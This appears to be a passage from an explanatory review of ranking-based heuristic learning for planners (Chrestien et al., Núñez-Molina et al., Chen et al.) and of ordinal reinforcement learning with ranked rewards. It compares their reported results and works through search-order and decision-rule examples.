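In the elevators domain, the distances from the ranking method had a root mean squared error of about 419, compared with 3.8 for regression. The planner still solved more than twice as many problems with the ranking. (Regression did better there with simpler features, but still solved only 22.)

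The no-mystery domain has many dead ends. The learned ranking ordered nearly all pairs of states on known plans correctly, yet the planner solved fewer problems with it than with FF alone. Garrett and colleagues suspect that missing a dead end does more harm than putting two neighbouring states in the wrong order. Their training states all came from successful plans, so the training data contained no dead ends.

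The order of heuristic values is not enough to determine which state the search method A\* explores next. A\* picks the state with the lowest g + h, where g is the cost of reaching the state and h is its heuristic value. Suppose state X has g = 2 and h = 3, and state Y has g = 1 and h = 5. A\* explores X first, because its total is 5 and Y's is 6. Changing X's heuristic value from 3 to 4.5 keeps the order of the heuristic values but raises X's total to 6.5, so A\* explores Y first. This is why *Exploiting Symbolic Heuristics for the Synthesis of Domain-Specific Temporal Planning Guidance* (2025) does not use its learned ranking in A\*. Its planner instead alternates between two queues of states, one ordered by the ranking and the other by an ordinary heuristic.

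In *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal*, Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues (2023) prove an exact condition for both greedy search and A\*. A search explores only the states on one optimal path if and only if, at every stage, the listed state on that path has a strictly lower total than every other listed state. The total is h in greedy search and g + h in A\*. They call the theorem trivial and note that finding a heuristic that meets the condition is as hard as solving the problem.

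The condition never compares two states on the path with each other, because the list contains only one of them at a time. In A\*, it constrains the order of the totals of cost and heuristic value, so the sizes of the heuristic values still matter relative to the costs.

Even the exact remaining cost can fail this condition in greedy search. Suppose one move costs 10 and leads to a state with a remaining cost of 1, while another costs 1 and leads to a state with a remaining cost of 2. Greedy search takes the first move, because 1 is less than 2, and returns a plan that costs 11 instead of 3. In A\*, there can be many equally good paths even with exact remaining costs, and the search may explore them all.

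Ranking also uses the training data differently. *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning* (2024) illustrates how a cost estimate can be exactly right for every state on a plan and still mislead the search, because a neighbouring state off the plan has a lower estimate. Training a ranking on the neighbours as well discourages this error. The ranking only has to place states on the plan ahead of their neighbours, so training doesn't require the neighbours' true costs.

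Chrestien and colleagues trained neural networks on solved problems from eight domains. These are some of their results, as percentages of test problems solved.

| Domain | A\*, ranking of g + h | A\*, ranking of h | A\*, cost estimate | Greedy, ranking of h | Greedy, cost estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators | 91 | 85 | 36 | 85 | 76 |
| Ferry | 98 | 98 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Spanner | 100 | 89 | 84 | 100 | 100 |
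| Sokoban, 7 boxes | 55 | 49 | 42 | 49 | 43 |
| Maze, 60 × 60 | 49 | 37 | 32 | 48 | 34 |

As the theorem suggests, A\* did best with a ranking trained for its own totals. The rankings in the table had the advantage of being trained on states off the path. To isolate the effect of order, Chrestien and colleagues also trained a ranking only on successive states along the path. In A\*, this ranking beat the cost estimate in 14 of 16 test sets, tied in one and lost in one. In greedy search, however, the ranking trained for that method only tied with the cost estimate in four of the eight domains, so their statement that ranking is "always better" is too strong.

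Núñez-Molina, Asai and colleagues (2023), in *On Using Admissible Bounds for Learning Forward Search Heuristics*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained the greedy version of the ranking method on their own small problems and tested it on much larger ones, where cost estimates did better overall. Each search could evaluate at most 10,000 states. Some of their networks learned a correction to the FF heuristic, and others learned the cost from scratch. The table shows the share of problems solved.

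| Domain | FF alone | Cost estimate, correcting FF | Cost estimate, from scratch | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Ferry | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Gripper | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.24 | Did not run |
| Visit-all | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Núñez-Molina and colleagues compared the ranking with networks that corrected FF and so had extra information. But networks that learned from scratch also beat the ranking on blocks and visit-all, so FF does not explain the whole difference. The ranking won clearly on ferry and ran out of memory on gripper. It used settings chosen for the cost estimates, although Chrestien and colleagues had searched for the best settings in each domain. These mixed results, obtained without tuning the ranking separately, are weak evidence against ranking in general.

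Núñez-Molina and colleagues also write that the earlier experiments did not test larger problems than those used in training, but this is true of only five of the eight domains. In the other three, networks trained on Sokoban puzzles with three boxes were tested on puzzles with up to seven, and networks trained on 15 × 15 mazes were tested on mazes up to 60 × 60.

A larger comparison slightly favours ranking. Chen and colleagues used 900 problems from a 2023 planning competition, where the test problems often had about ten times as many objects as the training problems. Greedy search solved 520 with a learned ranking and 502 with a learned cost estimate, both linear functions of the same kind of features. LAMA, a strong planner that doesn't use learning, solved 557. In numeric planning, where states also contain quantities such as fuel, ranking solved 66 more problems than cost estimates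 when both used linear models, and 7 more when both used neural networks. Chen and colleagues conclude that no training target is best in every domain.

Chen and colleagues also note that if a program treats ranking as classifying pairs of states, the usual training loss pushes the difference between the two states' scores towards 1, even when a smaller or larger difference would give the same order. They prefer to state the order as inequalities. Each state on a plan must rank strictly above the one before it and at least as high as the previous state's other successors. Because order is transitive, a plan of 100 steps needs only 100 comparisons between neighbouring states to fix the order of all 5,050 pairs.

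Later work extends ranking from states to actions. *Leveraging Action Relational Structures for Integrated Learning and Planning* (2025) learns to rank sets of actions and reports that regression performed poorly in comparison. *GADAR* (2026) ranks actions to try to transfer what it learns from one planning domain to another.

### Learning from ranked rewards

A planner can use a ranking because its actions have certain outcomes and it can abandon a bad path. An agent that learns by trial and error has neither advantage, but it can still learn from ranked rewards if another rule replaces the sum of rewards. *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) gives the example of a medical task in which no number of cured patients should make up for a death. The task's designer ranks the possible rewards from worst to best without assigning them magnitudes.

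Their version of Q-learning stores a list of counts for each state and action instead of a single value. Each count is the expected number of times the agent will receive a reward of a given rank, discounted for delay. For example, with γ = 0.9, if the agent receives a reward of rank 2 now and one of rank 3 on the next and final step, the counts are 1 for rank 2 and 0.9 for rank 3. The program divides the counts by their total, which gives proportions of about 53% and 47%.

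To compare two actions, the program calculates the probability that a reward drawn according to the first action's proportions ranks above one drawn according to the second's, counting a tie as half. An action's score is the average of this probability over the other available actions, and the agent prefers the action with the highest score.

This rule compares actions without using how much better one state is than another, even where that would decide which action is best. In the drone example, landing in the field is better than a crash and worse than a safe return, so it wins with probability 0.5. The two actions therefore tie, whether the field is nearly as good as home or nearly as bad as a crash. Of the two uncertain agents in the AI Safety Camp post, the first wins with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505, whatever the four states are worth.

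The rule does not protect patients from a small risk of death either. A treatment that cures 99% of patients and kills 1% beats, with probability 0.99, a treatment that never changes anything, however bad a death is. Zap and colleagues note that a designer could write a policy that always avoids the lowest rank, but that is a separate rule.

Comparing probabilities of winning can also produce cycles. Suppose an agent has three actions, and rank 5 is the best reward.

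| Action | Possible rewards | Beats | Score with all three available |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Rank 3 for certain | y, with probability 0.6 | 0.50 |
| y | Rank 5 (40%) or rank 2 (60%) | z, with probability 0.64 | 0.52 |
| z | Rank 4 (60%) or rank 1 (40%) | x, with probability 0.6 | 0.48 |

Averaging breaks the cycle, and the agent chooses y. If z becomes unavailable, the agent switches to x, even though it would not have chosen z. An agent that maximises expected utility never switches this way, because each action's utility does not depend on which other actions are available.

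Turning counts into proportions also discards how many rewards a run contains. A run with a single rank 2 reward and an endless run of rank 2 rewards have the same proportions. With numerical rewards, the endless run would be better if rank 2 had a positive value and worse if it had a negative one.

Zap and colleagues tested the method on Cart Pole and on Acrobot, where an agent swings up a two-part pendulum. They replaced each numerical reward with its rank and compared this with ordinary learning from the original rewards and from altered ones. To alter the rewards without changing their order, they subtracted the lowest reward from each and divided by 100. With neural networks and 1,000 training runs, the ranked version reached a success rate close to 100% on Acrobot, about the same as with the original rewards, compared with 60% for the altered ones. On Cart Pole, all three finished at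 a similar level. With tables, the ranked version learned Cart Pole faster than ordinary Q-learning did, but was slower at first on Acrobot. The ranked version took about 1.5 to 2.5 times as long to compute.

These results show that ranked rewards can be enough in two standard tasks, and that they protect against poorly chosen reward values. But the altered rewards were unusually poor. Subtracting a constant from every reward can change the optimal policies when runs can end, so the ordinary agents may have been learning a different task.

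Quantiles, which Gilbert and Weng proposed for reinforcement learning in 2016, also let the designer compare outcomes without saying how much better one is than another. The designer picks a percentage, and the agent maximises the outcome at that point of the distribution. For the drone, the outcome 25% of the way up from the worst is a crash if it flies and the field if it lands, so it lands. At 75%, flying gets it home, so it flies. The designer now sets how much risk to accept through the percentage instead of the field's utility. This is cruder, because at 25% the agent would ignore a 20% chance of a crash.
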